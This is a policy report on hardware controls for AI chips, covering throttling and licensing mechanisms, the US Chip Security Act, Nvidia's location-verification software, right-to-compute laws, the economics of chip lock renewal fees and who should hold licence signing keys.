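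A recent design instead slows certain kinds of AI work by degrees. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an Nvidia A100 running the calculations that language models use. They restricted the cache, a store of recently used data inside the chip. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed the processing of a user's prompt by up to 80% but hardly affected the writing of the answer. Making the cache take eight times as long to respond slowed the writing of the answer by 80% but barely affected the processing of the prompt. The simulated chip settled at its new speed within about 80,000 cycles, less than a twentieth of a millisecond at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

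Ma and colleagues favour a gradual limit because officials or operators may suspect a problem without being sure, and a complete shutdown would also stop harmless work on the same chip. The mechanism doesn't detect anything itself, so another system, or a trusted authority with a signing key, would have to decide when to use it. Other programs that rely heavily on the cache might also slow down, although the researchers found little effect on the rest of the chip.

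### How close these designs are to working

Ansari's review from April 2026 uses four ratings for mechanisms. "Currently deployable" means working systems exist, and "near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, while a "speculative" one has no clear path to being built.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main obstacle |
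|---|---|---|
| Renewable licence built on existing security features | Near-term | Commercial features are not designed to resist a state with physical access |
| Licence strong enough to resist such a state | Requires R&D | Stronger protection against physical tampering |
| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D | New chips take years to design and manufacture |
| Fixed set enforced by the chips | Speculative | No chip has such a limit, and no study shows how low it should be |
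| Limits on cluster size enforced by outside equipment | Near-term | Training methods that need less communication |
| Recognising AI training | Currently deployable with cooperative users | Users who disguise their work |

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a firmware proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six. CNAS expected leading companies to need between 18 months and four years to develop a properly hardened security module. Ansari cites an estimate of four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. On these estimates, if companies began at the end of 2026, hardened licensing would become widespread sometime between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

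The design by Ma and colleagues is more concrete than most earlier proposals because they specify the circuits and measure their effect on real AI calculations. They estimate that it would add fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit), and it reuses methods that chip designers already know. But they tested it only in a simulator.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Three include firmware-based offline licensing, four include kill switches and five include limits on the connections between chips.

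Koopmanschap and Barten also give a reason to doubt that treaties need locks inside chips. If every chip covered by an agreement is in a monitored building, each building's operator can cut the power to all its chips from one place. They see offline licensing mainly as a way to reduce inspectors' work and avoid complete shutdowns. A lock inside the chip has a clearer advantage when officials can't reach the chip, as happens with smuggling.

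But most of these locks would exist only in new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, of which hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Petrie's firmware design could in principle cover chips already sold. Petrie suggests making the firmware update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. Neither incentive would persuade a smuggler, who has no warranty to lose and doesn't buy through approved channels.

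## The Chip Security Act and the dispute over remote control of Nvidia chips

Congress is close to adopting the Chip Security Act, which would make the US government require some way of checking that exported AI chips are still where they should be. This is a milder measure against smuggling than requiring chips to have a licence to run, because a chip that failed the check would keep working. The bill has still become part of an argument about whether the United States or Nvidia could switch off chips in other countries.

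### How many chips reach China

The most widely quoted estimate is that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that supports the act, uses this figure in *The Chip Security Act* and values the chips at $5–7 billion, or about $36,000 to $50,000 each. The estimate is now two years old and comes from a 2025 CNAS report, which gave it as the middle of a range from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand. The range is wide because researchers have to extrapolate from the cases that come to light.

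Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone had diverted its AI chips. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

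The 140,000 figure excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. Those chips stay where the exporter sent them, so a location check would not flag them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued separate rules on such remote access. The rules require export permits for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

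### What the act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and House members introduced their own version a few days later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the two. Rehman has no legal background but quotes the main passages in full.

The March text covers advanced chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. Each would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether anyone has illegally diverted it. The term is broader than it sounds, because an inspector counting chips would qualify. The options include:

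- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- certification by a company with US headquarters, or its subsidiary, that it has the chips under secure control;
- signals that show roughly where a chip is.

One of these would be enough, and the Commerce Department would decide which. A data centre that keeps its chips off the internet for security could therefore comply through audits.

The committee also gave the department more time. The last column of the table applies if the March deadlines remain unchanged and the president signs the act in December 2026.

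| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism for exported chips | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Require reports of possible diversion or tampering | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | December 2028 |
| Require stronger mechanisms judged appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within two years of the assessment | December 2030 |

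Rehman considers these deadlines far too long, though the department could act sooner. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because owners who know when an inspector is coming can hide the evidence, while surprise audits would be harder to cheat. Another provision would let the department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, and Rehman would require it to do so.

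The rule on transfers within a country could affect the second-hand market. If one Malaysian company sold used accelerators to another, someone would apparently have to ensure that the chips still had an approved mechanism. The text does not specify who would pay for this.

A failed check has fairly mild consequences. If a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is still in legitimate hands, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must receive a report. The rule must allow reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, so an owner whose network connection had broken could fix it while the chips kept running. A chip with an expired licence, by contrast, would stop or slow down.

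### Where the act stands

The Chip Security Act was not law on 5 December 2026, but House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congressional leaders expected to release the full text within days. Both chambers would then have to pass the bill, and the president would have to sign it.

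The package includes two other bills on chips. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and others of similar power for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law if it stays in the package, but it could still be dropped. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House backing, to remove an earlier export measure from that year's defence bill. Negotiators may also have changed the March text. Faisal describes the act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the department could still choose the method.

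### Finding a chip by timing its replies

Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore. A trusted server there sends one of the chips a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and immediately sends it back. The signature shows that this particular chip has just replied.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server. A reply from Shenzhen in southern China, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

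An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster through the fibre. Radio signals travel about one and a half times as fast, so a cautious verifier would allow for a radius of 300 kilometres in this example. Timing replies to servers in several cities narrows the area further.

Delays inside computers and network equipment limit how precisely a chip can be located. Each tenth of a millisecond of delay adds 10 kilometres to the apparent distance. The Center for AI Safety puts the accuracy at about 50 miles. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either level of accuracy is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not to reliably distinguish two data centres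 in the same city.

The harder of a smuggler's two obvious ways to defeat the check is to extract the chip's private key and have a computer in Singapore answer in its place. Voltgrid News reports a warning that adversaries with enough resources could fake a chip's location.

The easier way to evade a location check is to disconnect the chip. A missing reply would not show where the chip had gone, but it would give officials a reason to ask the last known owner to explain. If that owner was a shell company that had since closed, officials might learn little. An expiring licence would still affect a disconnected chip.

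### Would the act allow a remote shut-off?

A location check provides information about where a chip is and leaves it running. A kill switch lets someone disable the chip with a command. A geofence makes the chip stop or lose functions when it leaves a permitted area.

The Center for AI Safety quotes a clause that would bar officials from reading the act as requiring any mechanism that may "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, and that lists kill switches and geofences as examples. The table applies this clause to several mechanisms, assuming it stays in the final text.

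| Mechanism | What happens if someone smuggles the chip | Could the department require it under this act? |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | An inspector may find the chip missing | Yes |
| Location signal | The chip appears too far away or does not reply, but still works | Yes |
| Geofence | The chip stops or loses functions | No |
| Kill switch | The chip stops if a command reaches it | No |
| Expiring licence | The chip stops or slows down unless the issuer renews the licence | Probably not |

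The act's clause on kill switches limits only what officials can demand under the act. The act would not require a remote shut-off, but Nvidia could still add one voluntarily, and Congress could require one in a later law. The Center for AI Safety's claim that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches is therefore too broad.

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the act in the House, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). It would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and a chip could not connect until the licence was verified.

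Foster's plan gives some support to the fear that tracking is a first step towards remote control. Location signals and licences both need chips that can prove their identity, and a reliable record of who owns each chip would help with both. However, a licence also needs an issuer and a check inside the chip that withholds computing power, and the March text would create neither.

### The argument over feasibility

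The act's sponsors said in May 2025 that the necessary technology already existed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations also wanted companies to validate the technology at a global scale before any law required it. The Center for AI Safety called this a catch-22, because companies cannot gain experience at that scale without deploying the technology.

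In November 2026, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had shown a different attitude in private technical discussions, where its representatives reacted to the proposal with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account, as Newsroom America reported. The Center for AI Safety also quotes Nvidia as saying that location-verification software is "technically feasible to develop", and mentions working prototypes on the H100. This supports Foster's account, which would be weak evidence by itself because it is a co-sponsor's memory of private talks.

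The two sides may partly have been answering different questions. Timing replies from a chip is clearly feasible when its owner cooperates, but nobody has shown that the method would work against well-funded smugglers across millions of chips.

The association's objection is also weaker against the March text, which requires reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law. If location signals proved unreliable, the department could use audits.

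### Nvidia's promise and China's questions

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors, or hidden ways to bypass security, in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits, and the US government had said about two weeks earlier that sales could resume. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained a back door.

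Nvidia denied the allegation. Within a week its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that a built-in kill switch would give hackers and hostile governments a single weakness to exploit. He compared it to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. The government abandoned the chip after a backlash.

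The Center for AI Safety considers the comparison to the Clipper Chip misleading. The Clipper Chip's secret design gave officials access to private communications, while location software would not reveal what a chip was computing. Companies would receive the location data and notify the government only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Nvidia's customers already collect more detailed data, such as each GPU's temperature and power use.

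These are good answers to the charge of spying, but they don't eliminate the security risk. Any extra software that accepts outside messages may have faults, and an attacker could try to exploit those faults to reach the rest of the system. The risk would be smaller than with a kill switch, because someone who took over a properly isolated location service could falsify a chip's position but could not turn the chip off.

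The Center for AI Safety also argues that the chip's owner would control the software. This protects honest owners, but it would also let a smuggler remove the software. If the chip can run without it, enforcement depends on someone noticing that the replies have stopped and following up.

Reber distinguished hardware back doors from optional software that the user controls, such as the tracking and remote-wipe features on phones. An owner who turns on Activation Lock decides whether the phone works again, whereas a mandatory shut-off for AI chips would give that power to someone else.

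China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it had a commercial reason to cast doubt on the H20. But foreign buyers had some reason to worry anyway. The harvesters from Melitopol had given them reason to take remote locks on American products seriously. Nvidia holds the key that signs its chips' firmware, and customers cannot easily inspect everything that firmware does. Nvidia could truthfully say in 2025 that its chips had no kill switch and still release firmware with one later, perhaps because a new law required it. Owners would usually have to install that firmware before it could affect them, so they would have some chance to refuse.

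Beijing renewed its objections in July 2026, when Congress moved to add the three chip bills to the defence bill. The Chinese government called the American measures a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

Supporters expect the act to help American exports, because officials who can tell where chips are have less reason to block sales to whole regions where smuggling is common. Their argument could hold for a buyer in Malaysia, who might accept tracking to get the chips, but the act offers nothing to a buyer in China. Some customers elsewhere might also prefer a supplier that does not track them, if they could find one with comparable chips.

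### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia has since required some customers to use location software. It introduced a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. According to Martin, the service is free and open source. It shows owners all of their GPUs around the world, monitors the chips' health and uses cryptography to check their integrity. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorised locations.

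Fleet Intelligence was at first optional for owners. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. The software will let them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It apparently remains optional for other customers.

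Nvidia did not mention any power to turn chips off in its announcement. Voltgrid News noted that the company also gave no starting date, list of chip models or penalty for refusing. Nvidia did not say whether BIS would receive data outside audits.

Nvidia can presumably refuse to sell more chips to a neocloud that does not comply, which gives companies that want to grow a strong incentive to comply. A similar incentive supports Nvidia's ban on GeForce cards in data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

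International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, seems willing to accept the software. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive there, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval to buy GPUs. He complained about the export rules, which had added new compliance requirements for customers who had already passed background checks.

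The requirement partly conflicts with Nvidia's 2025 post. Fleet Intelligence is still software and, as far as anyone has shown, cannot disable a chip, so Nvidia has kept its promise about kill switches. But Reber defended phone tracking as optional, and Fleet Intelligence will no longer be optional for foreign neoclouds.

Nvidia reports that the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. This shows that the software works outside a laboratory, which weakens the trade association's claim that tracking is untested, but it is only about 0.5% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in the estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cited. According to Voltgrid News, the signed reports the service relies on are available only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so evidence about the location of older chips, such as the H100, may be weaker. Few of the owners who have installed the service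 so far are likely to be smugglers.

### Montana's right to compute

Nvidia's argument for owner control concerns what a chipmaker should build, while a Montana law limits what the government there can restrict. Governor Greg Gianforte signed the Right to Compute Act (Senate Bill 212) in April 2025. It requires government restrictions on people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to serve a compelling government interest. This resembles strict scrutiny, the hardest test American courts apply to laws limiting fundamental rights.

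The law defines computing resources broadly enough to include AI chips, so if Montana required a licence for every AI chip in the state, an owner could challenge the requirement. The state would have to show a serious danger and explain why a less restrictive rule, such as requiring reports of very large training runs, would not be enough. A rule that only required owners to report a chip's location would be easier to defend because it would hardly limit how they used the chip.

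The Montana law still allows some kinds of control. It requires companies that use AI to run critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy. It also restricts only the government, so a Montana owner could not use it to challenge a lock that Nvidia put in its chips for commercial reasons. Colorado's repair law has roughly the opposite scope, since it restricts manufacturers' locks and barely addresses what the state may require.

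Other states have considered similar measures. In 2025, New Hampshire legislators proposed adding a right to compute to the state constitution. An amendment would protect owners more firmly than Montana's law, which a later legislature could repeal by an ordinary vote. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts legislation for conservative state legislators, also adopted a model right-to-compute bill.

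Like Colorado's repair law, these measures could not override a valid federal law, such as Foster's planned bill if Congress passed it. They could do even less about the Chip Security Act, because it mainly affects owners in other countries.

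## What the holder of a lock can charge

If an AI chip stops working when its licence runs out, whoever renews the licence can charge for it. How much they can charge depends mainly on what it would cost the owner to give up the chip. Someone choosing between two new machines can reject a bad offer, but an owner who has already paid for one may lose a great deal by abandoning it. A company can therefore have little power over buyers of new machines but a lot in the aftermarket, where owners buy repairs, parts and services. Economists call the extra income from this power rent.

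### The cost of leaving

Suppose a chip's licence is about to expire, and the issuer wants a single fee to keep it running for the rest of its useful life. Let V be the value to the owner of continuing to use the chip, R the cost of an equivalent replacement, and S what the locked chip would fetch if the owner sold it. The owner has three choices:

- pay the fee and keep the chip, which leaves V minus the fee;
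- sell the locked chip and buy a replacement, which leaves V − R + S;
- sell the locked chip and do without one, which leaves S.

Paying is better than replacing the chip as long as the fee is below R − S. It is better than doing without as long as the fee is below V − S. The owner will pay only if both are true, so the limit depends on the smaller of V and R:

highest fee = min(V, R) − S

For example, if continued use is worth $20,000, a replacement costs $14,000 and the locked chip would sell for $1,000, the highest fee the lock's holder can charge is $13,000. An owner who pays it is left with $7,000, the same as after selling the chip and buying a replacement. Spread over two years, the fee would be $125 a week.

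The formula omits the original purchase price because the owner can't recover that money by refusing to pay. The table lists the factors that change the limit.

| Situation | V | R | S | Highest fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked replacement available | $20,000 | $14,000 | $1,000 | $13,000 |
| The owner has less use for the chip | $9,000 | $14,000 | $1,000 | $8,000 |
| Switching also needs $4,000 of software work | $20,000 | $18,000 | $1,000 | $17,000 |
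| The replacement has a lock with a fixed $3,000 fee | $20,000 | $17,000 | $1,000 | $16,000 |
| The replacement has a lock with the same fee | $20,000 | $14,000 plus the fee | $1,000 | $19,000 |

In the last row, replacing the chip no longer protects the owner from a higher fee, because every dollar the issuer adds to the fee also adds a dollar to the cost of the replacement. The owner can escape the fee only if it stops using such chips, so the limit rises to V − S, or $19,000.

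Deere's competitors in the tractor market used similar repair restraints, according to the American Bar Association. The largest in 2018 were CNH Industrial, with 35% of the market for large farm tractors, and AGCO, with 7%. A farmer who left Deere because of its software would probably have bought another machine with restricted repairs.

An issuer will often charge less than the limit. It usually doesn't know how much each owner values a chip, and if it charges everyone the same fee, some owners will leave. A manufacturer that issues its own licences also has to consider how the fee will affect sales of new chips.

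### Kodak and the informed buyer

Buyers who know about a renewal fee can demand a lower purchase price. A buyer who would pay $30,000 for an unlocked chip and expects to pay $13,000 to renew a locked one should offer no more than $17,000 for the locked chip. The total is still $30,000, so the lock changes only when the manufacturer is paid.

Kodak made a version of this argument to the US Supreme Court in *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992, available from FindLaw). Kodak sold large photocopiers and microfilm equipment, and other companies' parts did not fit them. In the early 1980s, independent companies began servicing the machines for much less than Kodak charged. In 1985 and 1986, Kodak stopped selling parts to customers who used these companies, though it still sold them to customers who repaired their own machines. Its outside suppliers agreed to sell the parts only to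 Kodak. Many of the independent companies went out of business, and 18 service companies sued.

Kodak argued that it could not overcharge for service because customers would buy other companies' copiers, and it asked the Court to make this a general legal rule. The Court refused by six votes to three. Justice Blackmun, writing for the majority, noted that service prices had risen and that nobody had claimed that Kodak's equipment sales had dropped.

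Part of Blackmun's explanation was that buyers find it hard to work out what a machine will cost over its lifetime. They must estimate how often it will break, what each repair will cost and how much money they will lose while it is out of use. The manufacturer can also change its prices after the sale. Some large customers, such as state and local governments, did not try to calculate the total because they often had one department buy equipment and another pay for service.

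Existing owners also faced high switching costs. They had spent heavily on Kodak machines and on materials that worked only with those machines, so they would tolerate some increase in service prices before changing brands.

Kodak assumed that any overcharge would ruin its equipment sales. Blackmun replied that a price could be high enough to bring in extra money without driving away most new customers. Suppose a manufacturer has 3,000 existing owners and sells 1,000 new machines a year at a profit of $10,000 each. A one-time fee of $5,000 from each existing owner brings in $15 million. If the fee puts off 40% of new buyers for a year, the manufacturer loses $4 million in profit and still comes out $11 million ahead. But if it normally sold 10,000 new machines a year, the same reaction would cost it $40 million, leaving it $25 million worse off.

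Kodak also argued that its best-informed customers would keep prices down for everyone. Blackmun doubted this, because a company can offer those customers a better deal and overcharge the rest. Kodak's own policy might have had this effect. Only customers with their own repair staff could still buy parts. Those customers were likely to be large users and the most able to calculate lifetime costs.

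The Court decided only that the case should continue, and Blackmun acknowledged that Kodak might still turn out to be right. Lower courts have since read the decision narrowly, according to the FTC's *Nixing the Fix* (2021), a report to Congress on repair restrictions. Owners have a much better chance if the manufacturer changed its policy after they bought their machines. A court will probably reject their claim if they could have bought elsewhere and either knew about the later costs when they bought or signed a contract that included them.

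An AI chip owner would have a stronger antitrust case against a renewal fee that the manufacturer added through a firmware update than against one it had disclosed before the sale.

### When restricted versions help buyers

A lock also lets a company sell the same product to different customers at different prices, which economists call price discrimination. This can let some people buy a product they could not otherwise afford, or it can simply make others pay more.

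Suppose a chip costs $5,000 to make. Ten cloud companies would each pay $20,000 for one, while small laboratories would pay between $8,000 and $10,000. The manufacturer could sell a full version for $20,000 and a restricted one for $8,000, with a lock that makes the cheaper version useless to cloud companies but not to laboratories. The result depends on how many laboratories there are.

| | 10 laboratories | 50 laboratories |
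|---|---|---|
| Most profitable single price | $20,000 | $8,000 |
| Profit at that price | $150,000 | $180,000 |
| Profit with two versions | $180,000 | $300,000 |
| Who is affected | Ten laboratories can now buy chips | Each cloud company pays $12,000 more |

With ten laboratories, a manufacturer limited to one price would sell only to cloud companies, so the restricted version helps the laboratories and costs the cloud companies nothing. With 50 laboratories, the manufacturer would have sold to everyone at $8,000, so the restriction moves $120,000 from the cloud companies to the manufacturer without getting chips to any additional buyers.

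It is useful to check whether a lock came with a lower price for anyone. Intel On Demand's lock, for example, did not. Blackmun accepted that cheap equipment with expensive service could help buyers who were short of cash at the start. But Kodak never claimed to sell its equipment cheaply, and said it charged about as much as its competitors.

### What the FTC found about manufacturers' reasons

Manufacturers usually justify repair restrictions on grounds other than price. In 2019 the FTC held a workshop and asked manufacturers, repairers and the public for evidence. It received 68 comments and 22 responses to its request for research, and found "scant evidence to support manufacturers' justifications for repair restrictions".

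Manufacturers argued that independent repairs could cause injuries. The only incident they documented was in 2011, when a phone's battery overheated on an aircraft in Australia, probably because someone had left a loose screw inside during an unauthorised repair. The FTC found no data showing that independent shops were more likely than authorised ones to misuse customers' information. Manufacturers also provided no figures on lawsuits or damage to their reputations from bad repairs.

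Equipment dealers did submit a survey on quality. Of the dealers who had recently serviced modified equipment, 45% had seen modifications that removed or disabled emissions controls. But the FTC pointed out that the survey was about people who deliberately altered their machines, so it provided little evidence about the quality of independent repairs.

A lack of evidence does not prove that the manufacturers were wrong. Most of the 22 research responses contained no research, which limited what the FTC could learn about either side's claims. Two FTC commissioners, Wilson and Phillips, also objected that the agency had not fully analysed intellectual property, which might justify some restrictions. The Productivity Commission, which advises Australia's government on economic policy, reached a more limited conclusion in *Right to repair* (2021), finding "significant and unnecessary barriers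 to repair for some products".

A trade association for independent servicers of medical equipment told the FTC that some of them charged $150 to $250 an hour to maintain imaging machines, while manufacturers reportedly charged $500 to $600, with a four-hour minimum. No one who made a submission disputed the claim that restrictions raise repair prices. But the association's members compete with the manufacturers, and some of the price difference may pay for training or faster service.

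A high repair price can also earn a manufacturer money from customers who refuse to pay it, if they buy a new product from the same company instead. In early 2018 Apple cut the price of an out-of-warranty iPhone battery from $79 to $29. It had reportedly expected to replace one to two million batteries and ended up replacing more than 11 million. Its chief executive later told investors that the cheaper batteries were one reason for disappointing iPhone sales.

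### Documented and predicted overcharges

Few researchers have measured the effects of repair restrictions. Kahane (2022), in *The impact of the Massachusetts 2012 right to repair law*, studied a law that required carmakers to share repair information with independent shops. Kahane used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in Massachusetts with the change elsewhere over the same period, and synthetic control, which combines data from other places to estimate what would have happened in Massachusetts without the law.

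The law increased both the number and the market share of small repair shops. Keeler (2024), in *Tractor Troubles*, puts the increase in market share at about three percentage points and describes Kahane's study as the only one to measure the effects of a repair law. Kahane's results suggest that the missing information had been keeping some customers away from small shops. But Kahane did not measure prices, so the study doesn't show how much drivers had been overpaying.

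Evidence from the telephone industry supports the idea that lock-in weakens competition. American businesses with toll-free numbers once had to give up their number if they changed phone company. *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive* used contract data to estimate the effect and found, in preliminary results, that this lock-in had made the market less competitive.

Keeler's own work is theoretical. In the simplest version of the model, one manufacturer sets its repair price and decides how hard to make it for owners to do their own repairs. With one set of assumptions, restricting owners' repairs raises both the manufacturer's repair price and its profit by a third. Two competing manufacturers can also profit from restrictions under some conditions, even without the information and switching costs that Blackmun relied on. But buyers in the model must buy a machine and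 have it repaired, so they have fewer ways to resist than most real customers.

Removing a restriction would not necessarily make buyers better off, either. In the model in *Right to Repair* (Jin, Yang and Zhu, 2023), repair makes a new product more valuable over its lifetime, which lets the manufacturer charge more for it, but repair also encourages people to keep old products instead of buying new ones. According to Keeler, the new product's price in this model can therefore fall or rise as independent repair gets cheaper.

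The evidence that companies have used locks or withheld parts to take more money from owners varies a good deal in quality:

| Case | What owners paid or lost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kodak copiers | Higher service prices | Court evidence from the companies that sued; the Supreme Court did not rule on whether it was true |
| Medical imaging | Two to four times the independent hourly rate | Figures from independent servicers |
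| Deere repairs | Overcharges for dealers' work | An estimate by the farmers' expert; Deere settled before trial |
| HP printers | The use of cartridges they had bought | HP agreed to compensate Australian customers; no measure of overcharging for ink |
| Intel On Demand | Fees to activate built-in functions | Intel offered the functions for sale, but few customers wanted them |
| AI chip licences | Nothing so far | Predictions from theory and from the other cases |

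There is good evidence that companies have used such control to steer owners towards the companies' own products and services. The size of the resulting rent is much less certain, and any estimate for AI chips is entirely a prediction.

### What Nvidia could charge

Nvidia has not announced a renewal fee for its AI chips. If it introduced one, it would have considerable power over many owners, because it has roughly 90% of the accelerator market, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Nvidia's Trillion-Dollar Chip Market Has Friends and Foes Closing In* (2026). For most owners, the obvious replacement for an Nvidia chip is another Nvidia chip. If all new Nvidia chips had the same lock, these owners would be in the last row of the fee table, where buying a replacement does not free them from the lock. Older chips without the lock would limit the fee at first, but less and less as they wore out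 or became too slow.

Nvidia's competitors are growing. AMD's data-centre revenue more than doubled to $6.7 billion in one recent quarter, and Broadcom and Marvell help large cloud companies develop their own chips. Rapid market growth should also discourage Nvidia from overcharging existing owners, because doing so would risk losing new sales worth far more. This deterrent would weaken if sales slowed while many older chips remained in use.

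The informed-buyer argument fits the biggest cloud companies well. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chips. They can afford to study lifetime costs and can ask for a fixed renewal price before they place an order. Some also have another source of chips. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power than any other company, largely because it designs its own chips, called TPUs.

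But these companies' bargaining power might not protect anyone else. Nvidia could give its largest customers free renewals and charge everyone else, much as Kodak kept selling parts to customers with their own repair staff.

Small laboratories are more like the other Kodak customers. They have few people to study a contract and little influence over its terms. Many would also have to adapt their software to use another company's chips. Research papers still mostly mention Nvidia hardware, although mentions of AMD's chips rose from 251 in 2025 to 472 in 2026, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). A laboratory that rents its computing power is less exposed because it can change cloud companies when its contract ends, but it may still pay part of the fee through higher rental prices.

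When a locked chip is resold, whether the buyer or the seller bears the licence fee depends on whether the buyer knows about it. Suppose an unlocked used chip would sell for $10,000, and a new owner of a locked one must pay $4,000 for a licence. A buyer who knows this will offer only $6,000, so the seller bears the loss. A buyer who doesn't know about the lock may pay $10,000 and then have to pay the fee as well.

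Something similar already happens with servers. Jennifer Larson, whose company sells refurbished servers, told the FTC's workshop that IBM and some other manufacturers provided firmware updates only to owners who bought a maintenance contract. Without the updates, her company could not resell many of the used servers it acquired.

Nvidia could also profit from a lock without charging for renewals. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip companies might welcome hardware controls as a way to enforce their terms of service. Some customers have trained AI models on large numbers of gaming chips in breach of Nvidia's terms, perhaps to save money or to avoid export-controlled chips. If Nvidia could detect or prevent this, it could keep the gaming and data-centre markets separate.

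Gamers might benefit, since Nvidia could sell them cheap cards without losing data-centre sales, but AI developers would lose a cheaper alternative. If gaming chips that could do a laboratory's work cost $14,000 and the next-best option cost $18,000, blocking the gaming chips would raise R by $4,000. Nvidia could then charge up to $4,000 more for the laboratory's existing chips, or for new ones. A limit on how many gaming chips can work together would have this effect even if a government required it only to prevent secret training runs.

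## Who should hold the signing key for AI chips

A licence issuer could charge chip owners heavily or stop their chips by refusing to sign. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) conclude that whoever holds the signing key is the real authority. They reached this view while designing a vote in which people affected by an AI agent would pay to support or oppose letting it run, and the result would set the amount of computing in a signed licence. Their formula favours broad support over wealth by adding up the square roots of the payments on each side and squaring the total. Five supporters who pay 4 units each score 100, while one opponent who pays 36 scores 36. But the key holder could ignore the result and sign a different licence, and the chip would still accept it.

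Chandra and colleagues suggest giving the key to a regulator, an escrow agent (a third party that holds it for others) or a group of representatives who sign together.

### Four possible arrangements

| Key holder | Who can refuse a licence? | Who might come under pressure? | What if a key goes missing? | What if a thief copies a key? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The manufacturer | Its managers, from large customers or its home government | Chips stop unless there is a backup | The thief can license any chip |
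| One government regulator | The regulator | Its officials, from politicians or chip companies | Chips stop unless there is a backup | The thief can license any chip |
| Three bodies, with two signatures required | Any two of them | At least two bodies would have to give in | The other two can still sign | The thief needs a second key |
| International body with one key | The body, under its voting rules | Its staff, from member states | Chips stop unless there is a backup | The thief can license any chip |

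CNAS would accept a manufacturer as the key holder, but Petrie saw a conflict of interest, because chip makers might approve doubtful customers to avoid the bad publicity of refusing them. A manufacturer could also be too strict. Sastry and colleagues note that it could use licences to enforce its own terms of service.

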